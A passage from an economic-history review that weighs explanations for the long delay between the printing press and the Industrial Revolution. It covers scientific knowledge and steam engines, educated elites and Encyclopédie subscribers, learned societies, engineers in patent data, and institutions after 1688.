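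Chance may also help explain the lag. Mokyr and Voth describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti in which new technologies need large investments that cautious savers in a poor economy avoid. A few lucky results make people richer and more willing to take risks, so two countries that start out identical can develop differently. In a related group of "big push" models, factories are profitable only if many industries modernise together and create customers for one another. The necessary knowledge could then go unused for generations.

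Both explanations assume that modern production required large investments, but early British industry mostly did not require them. Mokyr and Voth point out that even the largest textile mills were small relative to the country's wealth, and that business owners commonly spread their money across several ventures. Canals and turnpike roads cost much more, but local investors seem to have financed them without great difficulty. A shortage of capital is therefore unlikely to explain Britain's long delay, though it could have mattered more in poorer countries.

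### Why gradual growth and a threshold look alike

Knowledge could also have produced a long lag without any threshold, if a small part of the economy grew steadily from the start but took centuries to become large enough to notice. The table compares two imaginary economies whose output per person is 100 in 1450. In the first, a modern sector makes up 0.2 percent of output in 1450 and grows by 1.5 percent a year, while the rest of output stays constant. In the second, nothing changes until a new technology becomes profitable in 1700, and output then grows by 0.38 percent a year.

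| Year | Gradual growth | Threshold in 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1450 | 100 | 100 |
| 1600 | 102 | 100 |
| 1700 | 108 | 100 |
| 1750 | 117 | 121 |
| 1800 | 136 | 146 |
| 1850 | 177 | 177 |

The two economies never differ by more than about 8 percent at these dates. Errors in early output figures can be larger than that, so historians could not reliably tell such economies apart.

Productivity estimates have the same limitation. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth, but they note that the very slow growth implied by Michael Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 lies within their range of uncertainty. Slow growth can also be hard to see on a graph. Jones points out that consumption in the simulation appears constant for most of history only because the graph covers such a long time. It rises from about $300 in 1000 BC to $559 in 1800, with large swings in between.

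Evidence from individual trades is more informative. If growth was gradual, some industries should have been cutting their costs long before the takeoff, and printers and watchmakers did. If there was a threshold, inventors should have known how to build machines that were not yet worth buying. Denis Papin's model steam engine fits that description, since steam supplied little of Britain's energy until long after he built it. Output figures cannot show which pattern was more important.

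## How scientific knowledge became working techniques

In Hansen and Prescott's model, a new technology goes unused because it costs too much. Inventors may also fail because they don't know enough to make their devices work well. Mokyr thinks this lack of knowledge was a main reason for slow growth before the Industrial Revolution. Europeans in 1600 had printed books and universities, but they understood too little about air, heat and materials to keep improving their machines.

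### Why inventions used to stall

Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, even if it is only the fact that the technique works. Mokyr calls this the technique's epistemic base. A dyer who knows only that a certain root turns wool red has a narrow base. The dyer can vary the recipe by trial and error, but cannot tell which other plants are worth trying. Once the dyer has found the easy improvements, progress stops. A chemist who knows why dye binds to wool can rule out most plants without testing them.

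Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that most inventions before 1700 came from luck, intuition and small improvements that slowly accumulated. People practised "mining without geology, water-power without hydraulics".

False beliefs could do more harm than ignorance. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick 2025) gives the example of shipwrights and bridge builders who enlarged a design by scaling up every part equally. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy but its cross-section only four times as large, so large structures often failed. Galileo explained the problem in 1638.

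In the eighteenth century, according to Mokyr, a movement he calls the Industrial Enlightenment began to apply the methods and findings of science to production. Lectures, encyclopedias and societies made it easier for manufacturers to find out what scholars knew. Scholars also learned from makers, who supplied better instruments and puzzles to solve. Sadi Carnot, for example, wrote the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824 after watching a steam engine. Scientific and practical knowledge each made the other more productive, so invention no longer had to stall.

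Even poor theory could help engineers, as it did with waterwheels, which had improved only slowly for almost two thousand years. Eighteenth-century mathematicians tried to calculate the best design. Their first answers were usually wrong, but their disagreements gave engineers such as John Smeaton specific questions to investigate with working models. According to figures that Koschnick cites, traditional wheels captured about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy, while the improved designs that followed captured 60 to 80 percent, about twice as much.

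### From air pressure to Watt's steam engine

In the early seventeenth century, suction pumps could not raise water more than about 10 metres, and nobody knew why. The usual theory, that nature abhors a vacuum, implied that a pump could raise water to any height. Torricelli found the explanation in 1643, when he turned a tube full of mercury upside down in a dish. The mercury sank until it stood about 76 centimetres high, with an empty space above it. The weight of the outside air was holding up the mercury, just as it pushes water up a pump.

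The empty space in the tube showed that a vacuum can exist. Air presses on each square centimetre with a force of about one kilogram, so it would push a piston half a metre wide into a vacuum with a force of about two tonnes. Guericke's air pump of the 1650s could create the vacuum, but working the pump took at least as much effort as the piston gave back, so a useful engine needed an easier way to empty the cylinder.

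In the 1690s, some years before his engine of 1707, the physicist Papin built what Mokyr considers the first workable model of an atmospheric engine. He boiled a little water in a cylinder so that steam pushed up the piston. When the steam cooled, it turned back into water and left a partial vacuum, and the outside air pushed the piston down. But the model was small, and because the cylinder was also the boiler, somebody had to heat and cool it for every stroke.

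Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, turned the principle into a practical machine. His 1712 engine near Dudley Castle pumped water out of a mine. It had a separate boiler and used a jet of cold water to condense the steam quickly. Mokyr finds it hard to see how Newcomen could have succeeded without the earlier science, although no record shows how much Newcomen knew of Papin's work. The engine wasted a great deal of fuel because the cold water also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat, so it made most sense at coal mines, where fuel was cheap.

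James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, found why the Newcomen engine wasted steam while repairing a model of one in the winter of 1763–64. He measured how much steam it used and discussed the results with Joseph Black, a chemist who was studying how much heat it takes to turn water into steam. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. He later denied that Black's theory had suggested the idea, but said Black had taught him how to reason and experiment.

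Watt still lacked money and an accurate cylinder. Newcomen had sealed his piston with a layer of water, which would have cooled Watt's hot cylinder, so Watt needed a much closer fit between piston and cylinder. The ironmaster John Wilkinson achieved this with a boring machine he patented in 1774, and the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton provided the capital. Boulton and Watt's first commercial engines began work in 1776.

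These engines came 133 years after Torricelli's discovery. Scholars explained air pressure and vacuums, and tradesmen supplied most of the parts that made the engine practical. Inventors needed some science but far less than a complete theory, since nobody properly understood the engine's physics until the mid-nineteenth century.

Steam also shows that the slow conversion of knowledge into techniques can explain only part of the lag. Of the 350 years between Gutenberg's press and the growth takeoff, 193 had passed before Torricelli's experiment. Scholars and craftsmen could not have applied a fact that nobody had yet discovered, however well they shared knowledge. Ó Gráda cites research showing that even after 1776, steam contributed very little to economic growth until the early nineteenth century.

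### Textile machines and the case against science

Early textile machines needed hardly any science. The historian Donald Cardwell, whom Mokyr quotes, wrote that they used nothing that "would have puzzled Archimedes". When Richard Arkwright and Jedediah Strutt built their water-powered spinning mill at Cromford in 1771, they looked for a smith, two wood turners and clockmakers who understood gears. The main exception in textiles was chlorine bleaching, which came out of chemistry.

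Textiles made up about half of British industrial output in the eighteenth century, so they are a large exception to Mokyr's account. If Archimedes could have understood a spinning machine, a delay in applying science does not explain why there was none in 1600. Too few people may have been able to make accurate gears, or cloth merchants may have had too little reason to want such a machine.

Several historians doubt that science mattered much to early industry. Robert Allen studied 80 leading inventors and found that about half had some connection with Enlightenment science, though a few, including the cotton spinner John Kennedy, made it only late in their careers. Allen explains mechanisation mainly by the incentive to save on expensive labour. Deirdre McCloskey also thinks science contributed little, and instead emphasises a change in how people spoke about work, profit and industry.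 John Harris argued that French scientists gave steelmakers such bad advice that, for a time, Britain was better off with tinkerers.

Ó Gráda largely sides with the sceptics. He points out that the Lunar Society of Birmingham, a club of scientists and manufacturers, had only about a dozen members and excluded even Boulton and Watt's most gifted employees. Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied 759 less famous people who improved existing inventions. Fewer than a quarter had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship, and only one in seven belonged to a learned society. Before 1800, 2 of the 124 people who improved textile technology became members of the Royal Society, compared with 31 of 73 instrument makers.

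Ó Gráda also gives reasons to doubt that access costs were low. Boulton and Watt guarded their methods closely. When the farming writer Arthur Young visited Birmingham, he could not even find out what workers earned. Ó Gráda thinks industrial espionage probably spread more useful knowledge than learned societies did.

These are serious objections to the idea that most inventors learned science from scholars. They are weaker against the idea of indirect influence, because a mechanic could learn a measurement or a way of testing parts from an employer without joining a society or reading Newton.

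Mokyr accepts that inventors such as George Stephenson and Henry Cort had little or no formal training, and Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the chief source of technical skill in Britain. He replies to the sceptics that science and craftsmanship were complements, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more. Watt's condenser would have been useless without Wilkinson's cylinder, but Wilkinson's skill alone would not have produced the condenser. Mokyr also argues that inventors adopted scientific practices, such as accurate measurement and controlled experiments, even when they did not use scientific theories.

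This describes steam power well, but as a general theory it is hard to test, because almost any successful craftsman could have absorbed some scientific habits. The sceptics' lists of inventors, on the other hand, leave out scientific influence that was never recorded. A better test is whether technical work that drew on science was more inventive than other technical work, and when that began.

### Did science and technology improve each other?

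Koschnick conducts the first quantitative test of this kind on about 286,000 titles printed in England or in English between 1600 and 1800. The titles averaged about 55 words and often summarised the book. He uses 6,266 works in subjects such as physics, astronomy and chemistry for propositional knowledge, and 4,784 works on trades, farming, navigation and instruments, as well as patents, for prescriptive knowledge.

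A language model trained on historical texts turns each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings have similar lists. Koschnick then calculates how innovative a title was:

innovation = similarity to later titles ÷ similarity to earlier titles

A book's innovation index is its similarity to titles published in its field over the next 20 years, divided by its similarity to earlier titles in that field. A book on pumps that scores 0.6 for similarity to later books and 0.5 for similarity to earlier ones has an index of 1.2. A second index measures how much a book borrowed from science. It compares how similar the book is to recent scientific titles with how similar the closest recent books in its own field are to them.

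Technical works that borrowed more from science were less innovative than others in the same field and year before 1720, but more innovative from 1740. Scientific works that borrowed from technology were no more innovative than others before 1740, but they were afterwards. In 1760–1779, a doubling of borrowing was associated with 10.6 percent more innovation in technical works and 8.3 percent more in scientific ones. Doubling is a big change, since the index of borrowing should usually be close to 1. A 10 percent increase in borrowing was associated with only about 1.4 percent more innovation in technical works.

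Some of the earlier failures were ideas that worked but were not profitable, such as a burning glass for melting metals. Koschnick also repeats the test with more than 40 other subjects, including poetry and law, to check whether the result only reflects changes in how people wrote. None of these subjects has as large a positive effect in 1760–1779.

The main weakness is the innovation index. For patents between 1720 and 1799, its correlation with the number of later citations is only 0.02, so it is a very noisy measure of an invention's importance. The results are also only associations, so they don't show that wider reading caused better ideas. Better authors might have read more widely and also had better ideas.

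Treating patents as a possible source of ideas makes the result for 1760–1779 statistically insignificant. Koschnick has a reasonable case for leaving them out, because few people could consult them. Until printed versions of important patents appeared in 1794, a reader had to know the inventor's name to find a patent, and the description could be in any of three offices. This is also evidence that some technical knowledge remained hard to access well into the Industrial Revolution.

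The link between patents and science is strongest in engines, food, glass, metallurgy, mining, pottery and ships, and is not significant in textiles. The sceptics therefore seem to be right about cotton, and Mokyr about many other industries.

English productivity began to rise around 1600, more than a century before Koschnick finds any benefit to technology from borrowing scientific ideas. The exchange between science and technology therefore cannot explain how that growth began. It better explains the acceleration around 1800, which came about 60 years after the benefit appeared.

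### Writing about progress

In Mokyr's account, people also had to believe that knowledge could improve their lives. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) look for this belief in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They find that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined the language of science with that of political economy became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment. Works with many industrial terms also became more oriented towards progress, beginning in the eighteenth century.

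In a 2024 draft, Almelhem and colleagues use a computer program to group words that often occur in the same books into 60 topics. They use these topics to measure how much each book draws on the language of science, religion or political economy. They take industrial terms from the indexes of late nineteenth-century machinery handbooks. A book's progress score is the share of its words that come from a list of synonyms for progress.

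In the draft, works of pure science were largely neutral about progress, and the most enthusiastic language appeared in works that combined science with economic and political questions. This fits Mokyr's idea that the Industrial Enlightenment was about putting knowledge to use, since astronomers could study the planets without expecting any economic benefit.

The word list may be a source of error because it included "rise" and "advance", as slides by Almelhem and colleagues (2024) show. The researchers checked for words with double meanings, but a book about steam engines might still mention rising pistons, and one about trade might mention rising prices. Some of the increase could therefore reflect subject matter instead of optimism. People may also have written more about progress because they could see it around them, in which case technical change partly caused the new language.

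The dates are uncertain too. The 2024 draft used 173,031 works and placed the separation of science and religion in the late seventeenth century. The published version uses about 50% more works and places the separation at least half a century later. The later date fits well with Koschnick's finding that technology began to benefit from science around 1740. However, both studies rely on English printed works, so they are not fully independent.

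### Lower access costs in Germany and Japan

Germany offers a more direct test of whether access to knowledge mattered. Economic societies, clubs that promoted useful knowledge to improve the local economy, spread there after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. They held lectures, awarded prizes for inventions, published journals and kept libraries. In *Flow of Ideas*, Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick (2024) locate the homes of more than 3,300 members of 15 societies founded between 1764 and 1800. They compare small areas of Germany to see whether those with more members later produced more inventions.

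The number of valuable patents between 1877 and 1914, relative to an area's size, was 21 percent higher in areas with twice the density of members. These areas also had 16 percent more exhibitors at the 1873 World's Fair in Vienna. Both comparisons account for differences between the German states and for how developed each area already was.

Members may still have lived in places that would have become inventive anyway. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore use distance from a society's seat to predict membership, because living far away made it harder to attend meetings. With this method, the estimated increase in patents rises to 25 percent. Before the societies appeared, areas near the future seats had not been attracting notable people any faster than other areas, which makes the result more credible. But a seat could have gained other advantages in the following century, such as better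 schools or railways, that also helped nearby areas.

Evidence from shortly after the societies began makes it more likely that they had a real effect. In Saxony, more manufacturing workshops opened after 1764 in places with more members, mostly in textiles, which the local society promoted with prizes. By 1849, Prussian cities in areas with more members had a larger number of highly skilled mechanics, but not of other kinds of artisan. Areas with members in the same society also later patented similar technologies, which suggests that members passed on specific ideas.

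The societies appeared three centuries after Gutenberg's press, so printing may have made knowledge available long before it reached the people who could use it. Cinnirella and colleagues acknowledge that the German evidence cannot show what started the British takeoff. The evidence also does not separate the effect of the knowledge from the effect of the business contacts members made.

Japan also had to overcome a language barrier. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, study codification, or writing technical knowledge down so that others can learn it. They argue that countries in the late nineteenth century could absorb British industrial techniques only if people could read about them in their own language. Only countries and colonies with access to such writing began to specialise in the industries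 that could benefit from it.

After the Meiji period began in 1868, Japan's government produced a vast amount of technical writing in a short time. Juhász and colleagues find that Japan did not shift towards industries that could use Western knowledge until afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that productivity grew faster in these industries than in others only once Japan had as much technical writing as Germany had in 1870.

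This timing is good evidence that difficulty in getting access to knowledge can hold back growth even when the knowledge exists elsewhere. The Meiji government was also changing schools, transport and the law, so codification was not the only possible cause. But general reforms would not obviously have favoured the industries that had most to learn from Western manuals.

Japan's experience also suggests that applying existing knowledge can take much less time than discovering it. Japanese engineers could read about steam engines that Europeans had taken more than a century to develop. A shortage of readable manuals may therefore explain a delay of decades in a country catching up, but it cannot explain most of Europe's original lag, because much of what the manuals would have contained was not yet known.

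## Whether a small educated elite drove industrialization

Technical manuals are useful only to people who can understand and apply them. Such people were rare in eighteenth-century Europe, and some economic historians think industrialization depended on them much more than on the schooling of ordinary workers. Economists call the knowledge and skill of the most educated or technically able people "upper-tail human capital."

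Average literacy provides almost no information about this group. If ten engineers settle in a town of 10,000 people, the literacy rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but they may be enough to design the machines for all the town's mills. English literacy could therefore stagnate even if an educated elite was driving industrialization.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, add a reason why such an elite might have had little effect for centuries. They think educated entrepreneurs contribute mainly by keeping up with new techniques, so the elite would have mattered little while techniques hardly changed and become valuable once technology began to improve quickly.

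### Two kinds of skill

In the appendix to the paper, Squicciarini and Voigtländer turn this idea into a model that separates the skill of workers from the knowledge of entrepreneurs. Skilled workers get more out of whatever techniques their employer uses:

manufacturing wage = constant × A × h^β

Here h is workers' skill, β measures how much output depends on it, and A is the region's productivity. A region with better-educated workers has higher wages, but this advantage does not grow from year to year. Faster growth has to come from A:

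A this year = η × F + (1 − η) × A last year × (1 + s × g)

F is the productivity of the best techniques available anywhere, and g is its growth rate. s is the share of entrepreneurs with scientific knowledge. Some new techniques reach every region, even those without such entrepreneurs, and η measures how quickly.

Suppose η is 0.05 and the best techniques improve by 0.1 percent a year, roughly the rate Squicciarini and Voigtländer assume for the time before industrialization. A region with no scientifically educated entrepreneurs ends up about 2 percent less productive than one where every entrepreneur is scientifically educated. If the best techniques improve by 1 percent a year, the gap widens to about 16 percent. The region with educated entrepreneurs grows faster while the gap is widening, and after that both regions grow at the same rate.

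Squicciarini and Voigtländer's model doesn't explain why technology began to improve faster. They take this as given, partly because France initially got most of its industrial techniques from Britain.

### Encyclopédie subscribers in French cities

Squicciarini and Voigtländer use subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work that Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert launched in the mid-eighteenth century, to find out where the French elite lived. About half of its illustrations showed manufacturing techniques. A cheaper edition appeared in 1777–79, and one of its publishers secretly kept a list of the booksellers who ordered it. These booksellers sold 7,081 subscriptions in 118 French cities.

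Squicciarini and Voigtländer have population figures for 193 cities, of which 85 had subscribers and 108 had none. Among the 85, subscriptions ranged from 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence.

French cities with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie grew faster between 1750 and 1850, the period that Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat as French industrialization. A city with about 5.6 subscribers per 1,000 people, more than three-quarters of the cities that had any, would have been about 38 percent larger in 1850 than a similar city with none. This is a big difference, since the typical city grew by about 45 percent over the century. The comparison adjusts for initial size, access to rivers and the sea, language, universities and early printing presses.

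Between 1700 and 1750, subscriber density had no clear link with growth. The coefficient is 0.008 for those 50 years, compared with 0.169 for the 100 years from 1750 to 1850. Halving the later coefficient to 0.085 to adjust for the longer period makes the difference only borderline significant. An earlier summary by Squicciarini and Voigtländer gives a better comparison because it uses annual growth rates and goes back to 1400. In that summary, the link is almost six times as strong after 1750 as before, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

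Literacy did not predict city growth. According to the estimate, raising the share of men who could sign their names from 30 to 70 percent would have made a city at most about 3 percent larger by 1850. This is better evidence than the comparison of English counties, which could not rule out a large effect. But the literacy figures cover whole departments, the French administrative districts, and may be inaccurate for individual cities.

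Squicciarini and Voigtländer also look at incomes, wages and the height of soldiers, since well-fed children grow taller. The table shows which of these measures had a statistically significant link with subscriber density and which with literacy or schooling.

| Outcome | Subscriber density | Literacy or schooling |
|---|---|---|
| City growth, 1750–1850 | positive | none |
| Soldiers' height before 1750 | none | positive |
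| Soldiers' height, 1819–26 | positive | positive |
| Industrial wages, 1852 | positive | positive |
| Farm wages, 1852 | none | positive |
| Disposable income, 1864 | positive | positive |

As the model predicts, literacy was associated with higher incomes both before and after industrialization began, but not with faster city growth. More schooling may still have made people richer, since departments where literacy rose most between 1686 and 1786 had taller soldiers in 1819–26. But rising incomes could also have led families to send more children to school. The contrast between industrial and farm wages is weaker than it appears in the table, because the two coefficients, 0.055 and 0.040, are close.

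Squicciarini and Voigtländer use a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839–47 to test how the elite might have raised growth. They use British patents to divide eight industries into four innovative "modern" ones and four "old" ones, and treat wages as a measure of productivity. In a district with more subscribers than 90 percent of the others, wages in old industries were 2 to 8 percent higher than in districts without subscribers. In modern industries, they were higher by a further 10 to 14 percent.

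This fits the idea that educated entrepreneurs were better at adopting new techniques, but the results for individual industries are less convincing. The coefficient for textiles, classed as a modern industry, is 0.060, not much above those for the old industries of leather (0.047) and metals (0.045). In Koschnick's data, English patents in glass and pottery were closely linked to science, unlike those in textiles, but French subscribers had almost no link with wages in ceramics and glass. Subscribers may therefore have helped industry through something other than science, such as money or business contacts.

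### Wealth, openness and demand for books

Subscribers needed money, since even the cheaper edition cost 384 livres, about half a year's wages for a carpenter. On a surviving list of 137 subscribers in Besançon, half were nobles or clergy, and only 17 percent were professionals, merchants or manufacturers. Cities with many subscribers could have grown because their rich residents invested in factories.

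Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that cities in areas with more noble families did not grow faster unless they also had many subscribers. This is good evidence that wealth alone was not enough for growth, but the number of nobles is a poor measure of merchants' wealth. They also point out that subscriber density did not predict growth before 1750, when these cities presumably had rich residents too. Wealth could still explain some of the later growth, because money for machinery, like knowledge of machinery, would have become more useful once there were better machines to buy. Squicciarini and Voigtländer accept that access to finance probably contributed, and regard it as a complement to knowledge.

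A general demand for books is a less likely explanation for why subscriber cities grew faster. A large Swiss publisher sold more books in cities with more subscribers, but its total sales did not predict city growth. Strong royal control over taxation did not predict growth either. Subscriber cities grew faster both before and after 1800, under very different political regimes.

Openness to outsiders is harder to rule out because the study doesn't measure it directly. Areas with more Huguenots (the French Protestant minority) in 1670 had more subscribers a century later, and their cities grew faster after 1750. Most of this growth advantage disappears when Squicciarini and Voigtländer account for subscribers. They conclude that the Huguenots' knowledge mattered more than a Protestant work ethic. But many Huguenots were also prosperous merchants, and a tolerant town could have attracted Huguenots,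 subscribers and new industries alike.

The subscriptions also date from almost thirty years after the growth period began, so growing cities might have bought more copies. To check this, Squicciarini and Voigtländer look at the 22 cities that had scientific societies founded before 1750. These cities grew about 20 percent more than similar ones between 1750 and 1850, but not significantly faster in the half-century before. Growth after 1750 is therefore unlikely to have created the whole pattern, though wealth or openness could have produced both the societies and the growth.

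### Scientific and literary academies

Comparing different kinds of learned society can help separate the effects of scientific knowledge from those of wealth. In *Early Modern Academies, Universities and Growth*, Zanardello (2025) studies European academies founded between 1650 and 1800, using an extended version of de la Croix's database of scholars. She uses difference-in-differences to compare the change in a city's growth after it gained an academy with the change over the same years in cities without one.

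Cities with academies at first grew more slowly than others, then about 10 percent faster in the following century. The gain came from scientific academies, where more than half the members worked on scientific subjects. Cities with these academies grew around 15 percent faster after 100 years. Cities with literary academies grew 4 to 10 percent more slowly for the first 50 years and had no long-term gain. If academies were only a sign of prosperous cities with leisured residents, cities with literary academies should have grown about as fast as those with scientific ones.

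Zanardello also finds that universities in cities with scientific academies improved by about 40 percent on an index of quality, which suggests that academies changed what scholars did. But Zanardello does not claim that the locations of academies were random. A city with ambitious manufacturers, for example, might have been more likely to found a scientific academy than a literary one.

The delay has two possible explanations. Academies may take about a century to affect a city's economy, in which case the first ones, founded in the 1650s, would have begun to do so around 1750. Or they may have begun to affect it only when industrialization arrived in the late eighteenth or nineteenth century, about a century after most of them opened. An average over academies of different ages is consistent with both explanations.

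### German cities that trained administrators

Educated elites seem to have helped German cities long before industrialization. Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2020), in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, study 239 German cities. During the Reformation, 103 of them adopted new laws, mostly between 1522 and 1545. The laws created public schools that poor children could attend for free, expanded medical care and poor relief, and required audits of public money. Reformers wanted the schools to train people to run cities and churches.

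Dittmar and Meisenzahl count the notable people in a large German biographical dictionary who were born in each city or moved there. The numbers rose after 1520 in cities with the new laws. Officials, teachers and clergy arrived first, and the number of prominent business people rose later. By 1800, cities with the laws were roughly 27 to 45 percent larger than similar cities without them. Becoming Protestant made no significant difference by itself.

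Cities that were already becoming more ambitious might have been more likely to pass the laws. Dittmar and Meisenzahl therefore use plague outbreaks in the early 1500s to predict which cities adopted the laws. Plague discredited city leaders, who often fled, and made health care a more urgent political issue. Estimated this way, the effects on growth are again large. Plagues at other times did not have the same relationship with long-run growth, so it is less likely that plague helped these cities in some other way.

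The evidence has two main gaps. There is no population figure for 1500 for 129 of the cities, because the main source did not record cities that small. The laws also improved welfare and administration as well as schooling, so the effect of educated people alone is unknown.

These gains came before 1800, a period in which Squicciarini and Voigtländer's model predicts that an elite had little effect. The gains and the model can still be compatible, because a good administrator can help a city without new machines. Cities could also have grown by drawing people from elsewhere, and most of the notable migrants came from smaller towns. Output per person in Germany showed no upward trend over these centuries, so a local elite could make a city larger without starting a national takeoff.

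### Why city comparisons cannot date the takeoff

Comparing cities shows where growth was fastest, but not why Europe began to grow when it did. If British machines made every French city more productive after 1780, the comparison would show only the differences between cities, not the average gain.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer also argue that the French elite had lived in roughly the same places for centuries. Cities with more subscribers produced more famous scientists between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. This helps to show that subscriptions reflected more than a fashion of the 1770s, but an elite that had stayed in the same places for so long cannot by itself explain a change around 1750.

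The size of the change is uncertain too. Squicciarini and Voigtländer assume that technical progress became about ten times faster, but in Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimate, English productivity growth rose only from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year. If the best techniques improved at those rates, the productivity gap in the earlier example would widen from about 4 to 9 percent. Manufacturing may have improved faster than the whole economy, but an elite's importance would still have grown less suddenly than Squicciarini and Voigtländer's figures imply.

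France's experience suggests that educated readers were not enough to drive industrialization. An entrepreneur could learn from the *Encyclopédie* that a technique existed, but needed someone else to make it work. France had many of Europe's best scientists, yet its manufacturers had to bring in British mechanics. According to research that Squicciarini and Voigtländer cite, more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century. The Risler brothers, who founded the first machine-building firm in southern Alsace, hired an engineer from Manchester.

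### Improvers and engineers in Britain

Britain's technical elite, mostly former apprentices, differed from the wealthy readers of the *Encyclopédie*. Few of the improvers whom Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied belonged to a learned society, but Squicciarini and Voigtländer report that more than half had either joined one or published about their discoveries. Many must therefore have published without joining. Publishing could help rivals, so many of these improvers probably wanted recognition or customers as well as the profits from keeping a technique secret.

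Squicciarini and Voigtländer think inventors, entrepreneurs and skilled mechanics tended to gather in the same places, because each needed the others. This is plausible, and the importance of mechanics in English counties supports part of it. But France has no comparable apprentice records, so the two cannot test whether cities with more subscribers also had better mechanics.

Some members of Britain's technical elite made invention their profession. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, links more than 11,000 British patents from 1700 to 1849 to some 8,300 inventors and their stated occupations. Engineers hardly appear among these inventors before 1760. They accounted for about 10 percent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 percent in the 1840s and almost 30 percent in the 1860s.

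Engineers produced more patents per person than any other group of inventors, and their patents were better by several measures. They also worked with more co-inventors and on a wider range of technologies. Joseph Bramah, for example, first appears in the records in 1778 as a cabinet maker, then as an engine maker, and from 1795 as an engineer. His later patents covered a beer pump, a planing machine and a fountain pen.

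A change of title could explain some of this. "Engineer" was a disreputable label in the 1740s and a prestigious one by the early nineteenth century, so successful inventors had more reason to use it. Hanlon finds that inventors worked with more partners and became more productive after they began to call themselves engineers. But they might have adopted the title because their careers were already going well. The French evidence is more persuasive. In French patents from 1791 to 1843, engineers were also more productive than other inventors, but their numbers did not rise sharply as they did in Britain, and many of them were British.

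Hanlon's explanation is specialization. People who design machines for a living get better at it and can apply what they learn in one industry to another. This could have sped up technological improvement, whose pace Squicciarini and Voigtländer's model takes as given.

The rise of engineers fits the timing of sustained growth after 1800 better than the start of growth. English productivity began to rise around 1600, long before engineers appear in the patent records. Even in the first decade of the nineteenth century, about nine in ten patents had no engineer among their inventors. Engineers may help explain why the burst of invention in the late eighteenth century continued when earlier ones had ended.

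Economic growth also helped to create the technical elite that then sustained it, because professional engineers needed steady work. The historian A. W. Skempton, whom Hanlon quotes, observes that Britain had large engineering works before 1760 but too few to keep a body of trained engineers employed. Before 1750, people with little training or experience usually directed such projects. As investors and Parliament approved more canals, docks and harbours, established engineers could move from one project to the next and train assistants who later ran their own.

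## Institutions as the missing condition

British engineers had steady work because investors kept paying for canals and docks, and investors pay only if they expect to keep the returns. Some economic historians think Europe lacked this security for most of the lag. A new technique raises output only where people are allowed to use it, can finance it, can sell what they make and can keep the profit. Economists use "institutions" to mean both the rules that govern these conditions and the bodies that enforce them, such as courts, parliaments and guilds.

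If growth required better institutions as well as knowledge, knowledge could have accumulated from 1450 with little effect on growth until institutions changed. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 is the best-known candidate for such a change, but it came too late to have started English growth. The sale of the monasteries' land in the 1530s fits the timing better.

### Lending to the king

A ruler who can take people's wealth at will discourages them from investing. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that good laws do not solve this problem if the ruler can change them. Growth requires a credible commitment, meaning a promise the ruler has no power or no reason to break.

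Loans to the Crown show why such promises were hard to make. A king who defaults keeps the money but loses the chance to borrow again, and the value of that chance depends on how much he cares about the future:

value of future credit = yearly benefit ÷ discount rate

Suppose a king owes £100,000, and being able to borrow is worth £10,000 a year to him. At a discount rate of 5 percent, future credit is worth £200,000, so he repays. If a war threatens his throne and he discounts the future at 20 percent, that credit is worth only £50,000, so he gains by defaulting. A king's concern for his reputation therefore protects lenders least in wartime, when kings borrow most.

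The Stuart kings did not reliably repay their lenders. In 1617 James I forced London to lend him almost £100,000 for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, then paid nothing for several years. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

In 1688 James II lost the throne to William of Orange, and Parliament gained much more control over royal finances. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lend. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest. Judges also became independent of the Crown.

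Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 percent of national output, to almost £17 million in 1697, or about 40 percent. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1731. When borrowing rises and interest rates fall, lenders have usually become more willing to lend, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the new government more.

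Other economists question the evidence on interest rates. In *Constitutions and commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh (2002) find that British rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, rose and fell with political instability, and moved with Dutch rates. A reform in London would not explain changes that also occurred in Amsterdam. In a later version, they report that the risk premium on British debt even increased in the decades after 1688. Their 2002 claim that British debt remained low for nearly a century is hard to reconcile with North and Weingast's figures, which put the debt at about a year's national output by 1720.

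Gregory Clark made a different objection in 1996, according to the essay *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*. He found no break in interest rates after 1688 and inferred that English property had probably been secure long before. If so, secure property cannot have been the missing condition. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still defends 1688 as a turning point, but credits different constitutional reforms from those North and Weingast emphasise.

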